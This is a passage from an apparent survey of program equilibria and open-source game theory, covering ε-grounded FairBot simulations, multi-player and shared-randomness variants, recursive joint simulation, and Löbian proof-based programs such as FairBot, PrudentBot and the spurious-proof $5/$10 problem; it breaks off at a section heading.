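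Random stopping also requires less agreement between the players than requiring exact copies does. The two programs may differ in ε and in spacing. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) states that one program's ε may even be zero, which turns that program into `mirror`. Only every other run can then end the chain, so it takes about twice as long.

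### How small does ε have to be?

Cooperation is an equilibrium only if no other program does better against the ε-grounded one. The obvious rival always defects. It gets 5 when the ε-grounded program cooperates at once and 1 otherwise, which averages

5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε.

This is no more than the 3 it would get by cooperating as long as ε is at most 1/2.

A program that defects only sometimes is harder to deter. Suppose the rival cooperates with probability *c*. The ε-grounded program then cooperates with probability *e* = ε + (1 − ε)*c*. The rival's simulated run and its real run make separate random draws, so its average payoff is

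3*ce* + 5(1 − *c*)*e* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *e*) = 1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)*c* − (1 − ε)*c*².

At *c* = 1, the rival's payoff is 3 and its slope is 1 − 3ε. If ε is above 1/3, the slope is negative, and the rival gains by defecting with a small probability. If ε is at most 1/3, the payoff rises all the way to *c* = 1, because the curve bends downwards, so full cooperation is best. The argument covers every rival that halts, since the formula depends only on the rival's probability of cooperating.

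A program that defects very rarely gains 2 each time, because it gets 5 instead of 3. The simulation makes the ε-grounded program defect at 1 − ε times that rate, and each of those defections lowers the first program's payoff by 3. Rare defection therefore brings no net gain if 2 is at most 3(1 − ε), which means ε is at most one third. At ε = 0.4, a constant defector gets only 2.6, but a program that defects one time in six gets about 3.02, slightly more than the 3 it would get by always cooperating.

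Oesterheld's 2022 note gives a bound of 2/3, but for a prisoner's dilemma in which the temptation payoff is 4 instead of 5. In that game, defecting gains exactly 1 whatever the other player does, so a program that sometimes defects has no advantage over one that always defects. Both conditions therefore give the same bound.

Even with a small enough ε, a player loses nothing by switching from the ε-grounded program to one that always cooperates, because that program also gets 3 against the ε-grounded one. The other player could then exploit it. Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium.

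### A repeated game in the program's head

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round, because it has no earlier move to respond to. Each run above it responds to one move by the other program, and the real action corresponds to the last round.

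The payoffs match too. Suppose a repeated game ends with probability 0.01 after each round, and so lasts 100 rounds on average. A constant defector facing tit for tat gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 104, or 1.04 per expected round. In the program game with ε = 0.01, it also gets 1 + 4 × 0.01 = 1.04. The bound of one third also holds in the repeated game, because a single defection against tit for tat gains 2 now and loses 3 in the next round, if there is one.

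Oesterheld generalises the method to other two-player games. A programmer can replace "cooperate" with any opening move, and copying with any rule for responding to the opponent's last move. Oesterheld proves that the program inherits properties of the repeated-game strategy these choices define, such as how far an opponent can exploit it.

The memory of one move limits which strategies the program can use. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that the program can't make more than one simulation per run without risking an endless regress when its opponent does the same. This limit rules out "grim trigger", which defects forever after a single defection, and strategies that also depend on the player's own last move. It also causes problems with three or more players, which the next section covers.

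The repeated game also exists only in simulation, and each program simulates a different one. One program's chain may last 12 runs and the other's 240, with different random draws. Two FairBots still cooperate, because every chain between them ends in cooperation. But if programs randomise their responses, the history one simulates may be largely unrelated to the other's.

### The running cost

Filan objected that it seems wasteful for two programs to go back and forth a hundred times only to reach an obvious answer. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* makes the same complaint about long run times. A larger ε shortens the chain, but it also makes the program easier to exploit:

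| ε | Average runs per player | Constant defector gets | FairBot gets against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.04 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.40 | 0.90 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 2.33 | 0.67 |

Oesterheld mostly agreed with Filan, but thought that a clever compiler could avoid much of the work. (A compiler translates a program into a form that the machine can run, and often removes unnecessary steps.) If it detected that two ε-grounded programs were playing, it could draw the length of the chain at random without making the calls. For two FairBots, it could also detect that every run just passes on "cooperate", and skip the simulation entirely.

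This means reading the opponent's code again, but a mistake would be much less serious than with `exact_copy`. If an extra space caused the compiler to make a mistake, the program could still run its opponent normally and would lose only time.

### Opponents that always cooperate

Against a program that always cooperates, the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates and gets 3, although it could have got 5 by defecting. Filan found this "pretty sad". Oesterheld was less sure, because whether to cooperate depends on where the opponent came from. There is no reason to cooperate with a rock that has "cooperate" written on it, but a program by someone who knows the literature may be part of a larger scheme.

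In Oesterheld's example, the other player picks a program at random from a list. The first program always cooperates, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first, and so on up the list. Defecting against the first program gains a player 2, but the second program defects against any player who does this, so cooperating with the second yields 0 instead of 3. A player who meets the first program may be in a simulation run by the second.

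Oesterheld also thinks the problem is hard to fix. A player wants to know whether the opponent would still cooperate if the player's own program defected. In a repeated game, the player can test this by defecting once, in round 20 for example, and seeing what happens, but a program that acts only once can't.

A program could run its opponent against a program that always defects, and defect if the opponent cooperates even then. Filan objects that this kind of check tests the wrong thing, since it shows how the opponent treats a different program. The check also causes a practical problem when ε-grounded programs use it on each other. Because an ε-grounded program cooperates with a constant defector 1 per cent of the time, each run has a 1 per cent chance of mistaking its opponent for an unconditional cooperator and defecting. Each run also has about a 1 per cent chance of ending the chain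 of simulations by cooperating, so two such programs would end up defecting about half the time. If they ran the check twice and defected only when the opponent cooperated both times, this would fall to about 1 per cent.

### Opponents that refuse to halt

Random stopping ends the regress that arises when two programs simulate each other, but it can't stop an opponent that loops forever on its own. Against such an opponent, the ε-grounded program cooperates immediately with probability ε and otherwise runs the simulation forever.

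Tennenholtz avoids the issue by using a programming language without loops. For other languages, he would require every program to reach an action no matter what the other programs are. The ε-grounded FairBot doesn't meet this requirement, because it doesn't halt against an opponent that loops forever.

A more suitable rule is to give programs that never halt a default action such as defection, as Rubinstein does for his machines. Oesterheld mentions this rule in the 2022 note. When the FairBot simulates an opponent that runs forever, it runs forever too, and both programs count as defecting. An opponent that loops therefore does exactly as well as one that defects, and the equilibrium survives.

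In practice a tester has to use a time limit, which a slow opponent can exploit by waiting until just before the limit and then defecting. The ε-grounded program can't finish simulating the opponent in time, so it is assigned the default move. Both players get 1 if that default is defection, but the slow program gets 5 if it is cooperation.

Cooper and colleagues leave the payoffs undefined when programs don't halt, and compare each program only with alternatives that do halt against the others. A program could therefore exclude every defection from the comparison by looping forever whenever its opponent defected, and even a terrible outcome could count as an equilibrium. For simulation-based programs in general, Cooper and colleagues close this loophole by requiring the other programs to still halt if one player switches to any program that halts at least as reliably as the original.

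### What does "robust" mean here?

Oesterheld told Filan that a game theorist at a conference had found it strange that nobody had formally defined robustness. Oesterheld accepts that the notion is intuitive. The formal results show that pairs of programs are Nash equilibria, which is as true for `exact_copy` as for the ε-grounded FairBot.

One candidate definition is that a program should respond only to what its opponent does, not to how the opponent's code is written. Filan noticed that this fails to require a program to treat two versions of `exact_copy` alike when they differ by only one space. The two versions behave differently, because each cooperates with a different program.

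Cooper and colleagues define a class of "simulationist" programs, which may use other programs' code only by running it against the submitted programs or other simulationist programs. Without the restriction on what the code can be run against, a program could run its opponent against a decoy that reads the opponent's text and reports on it through its choice of action, and the spacing in that text would matter again.

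This definition restricts how a program gets its information, but not how it responds to small differences in behaviour. If an opponent cooperates 95 per cent of the time, the FairBot with ε = 0.01 defects 4.95 per cent of the time, and both players still get a payoff of about 2.95. A program that always defected against an opponent with any chance of defecting could also be simulationist. Oesterheld says it is unclear how harshly a program should punish an opponent that defects 5 per cent more often, and that the answer probably depends on the game.

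## What changes with more players or a shared simulator?

The ε-grounded FairBot halts because each run starts at most one other run. In a three-player game, a program that checks both opponents starts two runs, and each of those may start two more, so a small chance of answering at once is no longer enough to end the process.

### Why random stopping fails with three players

Suppose each of three programs answers immediately with probability ε and otherwise runs both of the others. Each run starts 2(1 − ε) new runs on average. At ε = 0.01 that is 1.98, so the number of runs nearly doubles from one level of simulation to the next.

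Let *h* be the probability that a run halts. It halts if it answers at once, or if both of the runs it starts halt, so

*h* = ε + (1 − ε)*h*².

This equation has two solutions, 1 and ε/(1 − ε). The smaller one is correct because the probability of halting without any simulation is ε, and Cooper and colleagues show that as we allow more levels of simulation, one at a time, the probability of halting rises towards the smaller solution and never passes it.

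| ε | New runs per run | Chance that a run halts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1.80 | 11% |
| 1/3 | 1.33 | 50% |
| 1/2 | 1.00 | 100% |

At ε = 0.01, nearly all the runs that halt are ones that answered at once. The game has an outcome only if all three players' programs halt, which happens about once in a million games. Halting is certain only if ε is at least 1/2, which means each program ignores its opponents at least half the time. At exactly 1/2, the average number of runs is still infinite, because each level, however deep, contains one run on average.

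### Who defected first?

A program can avoid this explosion by picking one opponent at random and copying it. That works in a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which each cooperator gives 1 to every player, including itself, and each defector keeps 2 instead. If one player defects with probability *q*, each of the others defects with some probability *d*, where

*d* = ½(1 − ε)*q* + ½(1 − ε)*d*.

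The two terms cover simulating the original defector and simulating the other copier. Solving for *d* gives *d* = *q*(1 − ε)/(1 + ε). The defector gains 1 each time it defects and loses 1 each time one of the others does, so it has no net gain from defecting if ε is at most 1/3. The players don't need to know who defected first, because defecting punishes every other player.

Cooper and colleagues built a game in which this does matter. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives 3 to each of the three players, or defect, which gives 8 to the defector alone. Player 1 can leave the payoffs as they are, move 3 from player 2 to player 3, or move 3 the other way. If everyone cooperates, each player gets 6. If player 2 defects, it gains 5. Player 3 can reduce player 2's payoff by 3 by defecting in return, and player 1 can reduce it by another 3 with a transfer, so the punishment outweighs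 the gain only if both take part.

Suppose player 1 simulates one of the others at random and sees player 2 defect. Player 2 may have defected unprovoked, or may be punishing player 3 for a defection in a deeper simulation. If player 1 takes money from whichever defector it sees, the transfers nearly cancel, because player 3 soon defects almost as often as player 2. Player 2 then gains 5 and loses only about 3. If player 1 always simulates player 2, the result is even worse. Player 3 can defect, player 2 defects in response, and player 1 takes 3 from player 2 and gives it to player 3. As long as each program runs at most one simulation, no other choice of whom to simulate and whom to punish fixes this.

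### A shared list of random numbers

Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1. A program's depth is how many numbers come before the first one below ε. At depth 0 it answers at once. Otherwise it runs all the programs, including a copy of itself, at every smaller depth by removing numbers from the front of the list it passes to them. It then treats their answers as the history of a repeated game and chooses its own move.

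```
def correlated_bot(programs, r):
    depth = 0
    while r[depth] >= epsilon:
        depth += 1
    history = []
    for cut in range(depth, 0, -1):      # longest cut first
        history.append([p(programs, r[cut:]) for p in programs])
    return strategy(history)
```

Suppose ε is 0.01 and the list begins 0.62, 0.17, 0.88, 0.004. Three numbers come before the first one below 0.01, so the depth is 3.

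| Numbers removed | List begins | Depth | What the programs do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.004 | 0 | Play round 1 without seeing anything |
| 2 | 0.88, 0.004 | 1 | See round 1, then play round 2 |
| 1 | 0.17, 0.88, 0.004 | 2 | See rounds 1 and 2, then play round 3 |
| None | 0.62, 0.17, 0.88, 0.004 | 3 | See rounds 1 to 3, then act in the real game |

Each program now receives the full history, so player 1 in the transfer game can determine who defected first. No program can determine whether it is in a simulation, because the list of random numbers never ends, and removing its first few numbers leaves a list that looks like any other random list. A program can work out how many rounds came before it, but not whether any come after.

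Any group of these programs halts with probability 1, even if their strategies and positive values of ε differ. The proof measures every run's depth using the smallest ε in the group. Each simulated call lowers this depth by at least one, and at depth 0 every program answers immediately. The programs also halt if one player submits a quite different program that meets a few conditions, such as never simulating itself and never removing more than a fixed number of entries.

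Running time is a separate problem. At depth 3, a program with two opponents sets off 63 calls, because each simulated program repeats the calls below it. At depth 10 it would set off more than a million, and at ε = 0.01 the average depth is 99. But most of these calls are duplicates (only nine of the 63 are different), so a program that stores and reuses each result needs about 297 calls on average at ε = 0.01.

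Programs may also have private random numbers, which a player could use to defect unpredictably. Cooper and colleagues replace a simulated program's action with a special mark if the program has read its private numbers, and the others can punish the mark as they would a defection. The rule is strict because it also marks programs that read the numbers without using them, but no general procedure can determine whether the numbers affected the action.

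With a shared list, a folk theorem like Tennenholtz's holds for any number of players, as long as ε is small enough and each player's payoff is strictly higher than the level the others could hold them to. The theorem also covers payoffs that the players can reach only by coordinating their moves. Tennenholtz's programs, however, work without a shared list.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) had already used a shared random device to make programs stop together. Its programs simulate each opponent only once, but they can read the exact probabilities of that opponent's actions. A program that only runs its opponent can't do this.

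If nobody supplies a shared list, the players can make one. Each player includes a random string in their program, and the programs combine the strings to generate the list. No player can bias the list alone, because it is random as long as at least one string is. However, finite strings can produce only finitely many lists, so the depth has a maximum. A program that detected it was at that depth could safely defect, like one that receives a full counter. Cooper and colleagues hope that with long strings, calculating the maximum would take too much computation, but they leave the question open.

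### What programs can do without a shared list

Each program can instead use its own list and shorten it in the same way. The programs still halt, and each can still detect who defected first in its own simulations. In the transfer game, if player 2 defects with probability *q*, it gains 5*q* but loses at least 6*q*(1 − ε) from the two punishments, so cooperation is an equilibrium if ε is at most 1/6. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for all games in which, as here, each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action.

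It fails in games where the punishers have to act together. In another of their examples, three pirates share 30 gold pieces:

- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- A pirate who grabs gold gets 14 and the cooperators get nothing. (At most two can succeed, and the rest of the gold falls into the sea.)
- If two pirates hire a lawyer, all three get 9, whatever the third does. A single lawyer can't stop a thief.

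With a shared list, the pirates can cooperate until they see someone deviate, after which they hire lawyers in every round. A thief gains at most 4 once and loses 1 in every later round, so stealing brings no net gain if ε is at most 1/5.

With separate lists, the first pirate can submit a program that steals with probability 3/4, using a number just past the one that sets its depth. This number stays the same in all the nested calls, so the program steals in every round of a simulation or in none. Each of the other two pirates therefore sees a theft at most three quarters of the time, however many rounds they simulate. They see it independently, so both hire lawyers in at most 9/16 of games. The thief gets 9 in those games and averages 13 in the rest, or 10.75 overall, which is more than the 10 from cooperating. If the others punish by grabbing gold themselves, the thief still averages about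 10.66.

More elaborate simulation can help in some games. Suppose one player has $3 and can keep it or send it to a second player, which doubles it to $6. The second player can keep all $6 or return $4. Uncorrelated ε-grounded programs can't sustain sending and returning, but a much simpler pair of programs can. The second player's program always returns the $4. The first player's program runs it twice with fresh random numbers and sends the money only if it returns the $4 both times. Running it once would not be enough, because a second player who kept all $6 a quarter of the time would average $2.25, more than the $2 from always returning $4. Against two checks, that player would average only about $1.69.

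No such refinement works in the pirate game. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, no simulationist programs that meet their halting condition make full cooperation an equilibrium in that game. The proof assigns each run a depth, the length of the longest chain of simulations it starts. A program can detect only deviations at smaller depths than its own.

Let *t* be the largest number such that the first pirate's depth is at least *t* in three quarters of games or more, and suppose that this pirate steals in exactly those games. To make the theft unprofitable, the second pirate must notice it at least three quarters of the time, and so must have a depth of at least *t* + 1 that often. But then the second pirate could steal at those depths, and the first would need a depth of at least *t* + 2 that often, which contradicts the choice of *t*. It is still unknown exactly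 which outcomes simulation can sustain without shared randomness.

### One device that simulates everybody

Kovarik and colleagues study what they call recursive joint simulation. A single device, rather than each player, simulates all the players together and shows everyone the result before they act. The simulated players have the same device, so their simulation contains another one, and so on. At each level there is a small probability, such as 1 per cent, that the device doesn't run the simulation and the players at that level must act without seeing anything.

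```
def joint_history(players):
    if random() < refusal:
        seen = []                        # the device refuses
    else:
        seen = joint_history(players)    # one simulation of everybody
    moves = [player(seen) for player in players]
    return seen + [moves]
```

If the device agrees twice and then refuses, the innermost players act first. The players one level up see that round and then act, and the real players see both rounds and act last. Only the real players' moves determine the payoffs. Each call starts at most one more call, however many players there are, so the chain ends just as the FairBot's does. At a refusal rate of 1 per cent, it ends after 100 rounds on average.

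The order of events again resembles a repeated game, and in this case Kovarik and colleagues prove that the game with the device is equivalent to one. The equivalent repeated game continues after each round with probability *s*, where *s* is the probability that the device agrees to simulate.

1. Round *k* of the repeated game takes place with probability *s*ᵏ⁻¹, and it is the last round with probability *s*ᵏ⁻¹(1 − *s*).
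2. Suppose the game pays for every round, but multiplies each payoff by 1 − *s*. Round *k* then has an average weight of *s*ᵏ⁻¹(1 − *s*). If the game instead pays the full amount for the last round only, the weight is the same.
3. The device's game is the version that pays for the last round only, with the deepest simulation as round 1. The device settles how many rounds there will be before anybody acts, but the players don't learn this, so it makes no difference to their choices.

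Any set of strategies therefore earns the same average payoffs in the device's game as in the repeated game, so the folk theorem for repeated games also applies to the device's game, for any number of players. The correlated ε-grounded programs can be seen as a version of this device that needs no central operator.

### How often must the device simulate?

In the prisoner's dilemma, the players can now use grim trigger, which never forgives a defection. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two such players always get 3. A player who defects gets 5 if the current round is the real one, which has probability 1 − *s*. Otherwise later rounds follow, the opponent defects in all of them, and the player gets at most 1. (What a player inside the nest should believe about its position is the subject of a later section.) Defecting therefore earns at most

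5(1 − *s*) + *s* = 5 − 4*s*,

which is no more than 3 if *s* is at least 1/2. At that threshold the device runs only one simulation on average. The ε-grounded FairBot needs to simulate at least two thirds of the time in the same game, because it punishes each defection only once.

Grim trigger is also fragile because it never forgives a defection. If *s* is 0.99 and each player defects by mistake in 1 per cent of rounds, the real players see a history without mistakes only about a third of the time. A strategy that eventually forgives would handle mistakes better, and the equivalence with repeated games covers such strategies too.

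A single simulation that contains no further simulations doesn't lead the players to cooperate, even if it is certain to happen. Players who have just watched a simulation know that they are real and that nobody will respond to what they do, so they defect. The simulated players can't change this by cooperating. The situation is like a prisoner's dilemma played twice in which only the second round counts.

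Any fixed limit on the depth causes the same problem. Suppose the device agrees with probability 0.8 at each of the first three levels and then always refuses. Players who see three rounds know they are real and defect. Players who see two rounds know that anyone after them will defect regardless, so they defect as well, and so on down to the innermost players. Some other games allow cooperation over a known number of rounds, but the prisoner's dilemma doesn't.

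### Running the device in practice

Somebody has to operate the device, and the players must be unable to tell its simulations from reality. Kovarik and colleagues give an example in which this is easy. Alice and Bob would each donate more to a charity if the other did too. They authorise a third person, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 for each of them. Each gives her a program that takes the list of earlier simulated donations and returns an amount. Cecile runs the nested simulation and pays what the outermost programs return. The programs receive only this list, so they cannot detect which level they are on. If the programs had to make the payments through their owners' online bank accounts, Cecile would need to build convincing copies of the banks' systems.

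### Unfair equilibria

The folk theorem also allows outcomes that favour one player. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and one player can use grim trigger as a threat. In an example from Kovarik and colleagues, one player defects whenever the number of simulated rounds is divisible by 10, demands that the other always cooperate, and defects for good if the other refuses. With *s* = 0.99 and the usual payoffs, the exploited player averages about 2.69 and the other about 3.21. The exploited player does better by accepting, since refusing would leave it with about 1.

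Kovarik and colleagues expect the device to make everyone better off in practice, because players will choose to hand their decision to a program only if they expect to gain. Voluntary participation would rule out payoffs below what the players get without the device, which is 1 each in the prisoner's dilemma. It would not ensure an even split, since a player who expects 1.01 still gains by taking part.

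## Can proofs about the other program replace simulation?

A program can find out what its opponent will do by running the opponent's code or by proving what the code will do. The proof is easy if the code's only line is `return "cooperate"`. A program that searches for a proof never runs its opponent, so no chain of simulations can start.

### FairBot

The best-known program of this kind is FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) presents FairBot, building on unpublished work by Vladimir Slepnev.

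```
def fairbot(opponent):
    if provable("opponent(fairbot) == 'cooperate'"):
        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

The proofs use Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Programs and proofs are texts, which can be coded as numbers, so PA can express statements about programs and about its own proofs. As long as PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

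Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, though this result is less obvious. Each seems to wait for a proof about the other, so one would expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, himself included, all got this wrong at first.

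### Löb's theorem

Write □φ for "PA can prove φ". One might expect PA to accept □φ → φ ("if φ is provable, then φ is true") for every sentence φ. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it does so only for sentences it can already prove:

If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

Suppose φ is the false statement 0 = 1. Then □φ → φ means that PA never proves 0 = 1, or equivalently, that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA could prove its own consistency, it would also prove 0 = 1. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) points out that this special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

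*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) outlines the usual proof. The proof starts with a sentence Ψ that means "if this sentence is provable, then φ". Such sentences exist for the same reason that programs can use their own source code. The assumption is that PA proves □φ → φ.

1. If Ψ is provable, PA can prove what Ψ says, and it can also check the proof and conclude that Ψ is provable. Together these give a proof of φ, so □Ψ → □φ.
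2. Combining this with the assumption gives □Ψ → φ.
3. That is exactly what Ψ says, so PA has now proved Ψ.
4. PA can check this proof too, which gives □Ψ, and line 2 then gives φ.

For the two FairBots, let *A* be "the first cooperates with the second" and *B* be "the second cooperates with the first".

1. □*A* → *B*, because the second FairBot cooperates if there is a proof of *A*.
2. □*B* → *A*, for the same reason.
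3. □(*A* and *B*) → (□*A* and □*B*), because a proof of both statements contains a proof of each.
4. □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*), from the first three lines.
5. *A* and *B*, by Löb's theorem.

PA can prove the first two lines from the programs' code. The last line means that a proof of mutual cooperation exists, so each FairBot's search succeeds and both cooperate, although neither has run the other. The argument doesn't depend on the programs being alike. Barasz and colleagues note that two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or, within limits, use different axioms.

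### Why there is only one solution

The second section described predictions and actions as equations, which could have one solution, several or none. In 2011, Wiebe van der Hoek, Cees Witteveen and Michael Wooldridge used a similar approach to try to make cooperation more robust. Their programs' actions depend on each other's output, and a tool called a model checker tests candidate outcomes to find fixed points, which satisfy every condition. Barasz and colleagues object that many interesting cases have several fixed points or none, so the method doesn't tell a program what to do.

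Replacing "the other program cooperates" with "it is provable that the other program cooperates" removes the problem. Let *p* mean that a program cooperates with a copy of itself.

| Rule | Plain equation | Solutions | Version with proofs | Only solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate if the copy cooperates | *p* = *p* | Either action | *p* ↔ □*p* | Cooperate |
| Cooperate unless the copy defects | *p* = *p* | Either action | *p* ↔ not □(not *p*) | Defect |
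| Cooperate unless the copy cooperates | *p* = not *p* | None | *p* ↔ not □*p* | Cooperate |

The first row is FairBot. The last row is the stubborn rule that had no consistent outcome before. When this program searches for a proof that its copy cooperates, it finds none, so it cooperates. The copy cooperates too, but PA can't prove this, so there is no contradiction.

Barasz and colleagues show that there is exactly one solution if every mention of another program's action is inside a □, and they wrote software that finds it. The calculation starts at level 0, where every □ statement counts as true. At each later level, □φ counts as true if φ was true at all the lower levels. The program's action is the value that *p* settles on.

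| Value of *p* | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate if the copy cooperates | true | true | true | true |
| Cooperate unless the copy defects | false | false | false | false |
| Cooperate unless the copy cooperates | false | true | true | true |

Each level depends only on the levels below it, as `factorial(n)` depends on `factorial(n - 1)`. The plain equations have no such order because *p* refers to itself directly.

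The second row of these tables is one of the surprising results that Critch and colleagues collected. They call the program CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection". Two CUPODs defect against each other, even though CUPOD cooperates by default and so looks friendlier than FairBot. The proof uses the same Löbian argument that shows two FairBots cooperate. Critch and colleagues suggest that two organisations that cooperate only because they don't understand each other well may start defecting once they become more transparent to each other.

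They also conjectured that FairBot would defect against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperated. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot turns it into CUPOD, which suggests that the two must take opposite actions. FairBot is never exploited, so it would have to be the one that defects. But the proof checker might not treat the two words alike, so this argument was incomplete. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, designed a proof system in which swapping the two actions turns every proof into another valid proof of the same length, and the conjecture is true in that system.

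### What PrudentBot gains

Like the ε-grounded program, FairBot gets only 3 against a program that always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot adds a second condition to FairBot's. It cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against a program that always defects.

| Opponent | FairBot gets | PrudentBot gets |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3 | 5 |
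| Always defects | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 3 |

The second condition needs stronger axioms. FairBot defects against a constant defector because its search fails, so proving that it defects requires proving that PA has no proof of a certain false statement. An inconsistent PA would prove every statement, so this would also prove that PA is consistent, which PA can't do. PrudentBot therefore checks the second condition in PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. If it used PA for both conditions, it would no longer cooperate with itself.

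This check tests how the opponent treats a different program. Filan objected to such checks for that reason, but Barasz and colleagues prove that programs of this type need one. Suppose a program's choice depends only on what it can prove about its own match, and it provably cooperates with FairBot. Then FairBot provably cooperates in return. A constant cooperator also provably cooperates, so the program can't distinguish the two and has to cooperate with both.

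Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting a constant cooperator with the example of a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus could have mutated and put its host in hospital but didn't, so it has formally cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma. Nobody would infect their friends in return. Barasz and colleagues add that this would change if the virus could predict its host's behaviour and respond to it.

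No program of this type, including PrudentBot, is the best against every opponent. If two such programs ever behave differently, some third program cooperates with the first and defects against the second.

### Searches that end

FairBot as written can never return "defect", because if there is no proof that the opponent cooperates, its unlimited search never ends. Critch replaces it with a version that considers only proofs of at most *k* characters. There are finitely many of these, so the program always halts. It halts even against an opponent that loops forever, because it only reads the opponent's code and doesn't run it. The ε-grounded FairBot usually fails to halt against such an opponent.

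The Löbian argument still works when the limit is large enough, because Critch proves a version of the theorem that allows for the limit. Let *p*(*k*) be a statement about programs with limit *k*, such as "two FairBots with limit *k* cooperate". Suppose the proof system can show, for every *k*, that *p*(*k*) is true if it has a proof of at most *k* characters. Then the system can prove *p*(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold. The proof fits within the limit because it uses general facts about the search instead of listing every step. The proof must include the number *k*, but a limit of a trillion characters takes only 13 digits to write. Two FairBots with different limits also cooperate if both limits are large enough.

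Critch and colleagues point out that a CUPOD with too small a limit, such as ten characters, cooperates even with a constant defector, because the proof that the defector defects is longer than the limit. They estimate that a billion characters would be plenty for this proof. No one yet knows how large the limit must be for two FairBots to cooperate, which Levine lists as an open problem.

Duclaux and colleagues have checked the cooperation result in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. Language models wrote most of the formalisation's roughly 159,000 lines. About 96,000 of those lines prove that the system can verify its own proofs using limited resources, which earlier work had assumed.

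They also answered a question from Critch and colleagues by building a PrudentBot with a length limit, but it is unknown whether this bot cooperates with FairBot or with itself. To cooperate, it has to prove that another search of up to *k* characters fails, and that proof may itself be longer than *k* characters. For example, suppose a program looks for a proof of at most *k* characters that it defects, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be wrong, so it defects. The statement "this program defects" is therefore true but has no proof of at most *k* characters. If PrudentBot's proofs are also too long, two PrudentBots with the same limit both defect.

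### Taking $5 instead of $10

An agent can also use proofs to reason about its own choices. The agent in the second section tried to compare its payoffs in Newcomb's problem by running the environment, and it never finished. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that instead looks for proofs of what the environment pays if the agent's own program returns a given answer. Because the predictor calls that same program, a short proof shows that the payoff is $1,000,000 if the program returns "one", and another shows that it is $1,000 if the program returns "both". An agent that acts on these two proofs takes one box.

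This kind of reasoning can go badly wrong, even in a much easier problem. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, consider an agent that may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible:

```
def universe():
    return agent()            # the agent gets the bill it takes

def agent():
    # look for a proof, with x greater than y, of:
    # "if agent() == 5 then universe() == x, and
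    #  if agent() == 10 then universe() == y"
    if found_such_a_proof():
        return 5
    return 10
```

The agent takes the $10 unless it can prove that taking the $5 is better. Yet if it searches for a proof for long enough, it takes the $5. To see why, let *P* be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0".

1. Suppose *P* is provable. The agent then finds a proof that taking the $5 pays more, so it takes the $5.
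2. The first half of *P* is then true, because the agent takes the $5 and gets $5.
3. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
4. So if *P* is provable, *P* is true. The agent's proof system can verify this from the code, so it proves □*P* → *P*.
5. By Löb's theorem, *P* is provable. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

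Every step is valid, and *P* is true. But *P* is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10, so it is a mistake to use *P* to predict what would happen if the agent took the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, and more thinking doesn't help the agent avoid it.

Specialists have made a similar mistake. Critch and colleagues described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and stated that it would cooperate with an opponent that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues show that, with a large enough limit on proof length, it defects against every opponent. If the program provably defects, then "I cooperate" is provably false, so the whole conditional is provable and the program defects. Because this reasoning can itself be proved, Löb's theorem implies that the program does defect.

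One possible repair is for the agent to search for short proofs first and act on the first one that gives a payoff for each action. With the two bills, the correct proof is very short, so the agent takes the $10. But in a more complicated world, the correct proof has to cover everything that would happen after the agent took the $10. A spurious proof can leave all of this out by showing that the agent won't take the $10.

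*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes another repair, in which the agent defies any proof that it will take a particular action. Before comparing payoffs, the agent looks for a proof that it will take the $5 and, if it finds one, takes the $10. If it finds a proof that it will take the $10, it takes the $5. If the proof system proves only true statements, neither proof can exist, because the agent would make the proven statement false.

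This also rules out the spurious proof. It is easy to prove that the agent gets $10 if it takes the $10. Combined with a proof that it gets $0 if it takes the $10, this would prove that it doesn't take the $10 and therefore takes the $5, but no proof that it takes the $5 can exist. The agent is left with the correct proofs and takes the $10. It never has to carry out its threat, but the first search must be long enough to find any proof that would follow from a spurious one.

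### Do the two kinds of program cooperate?

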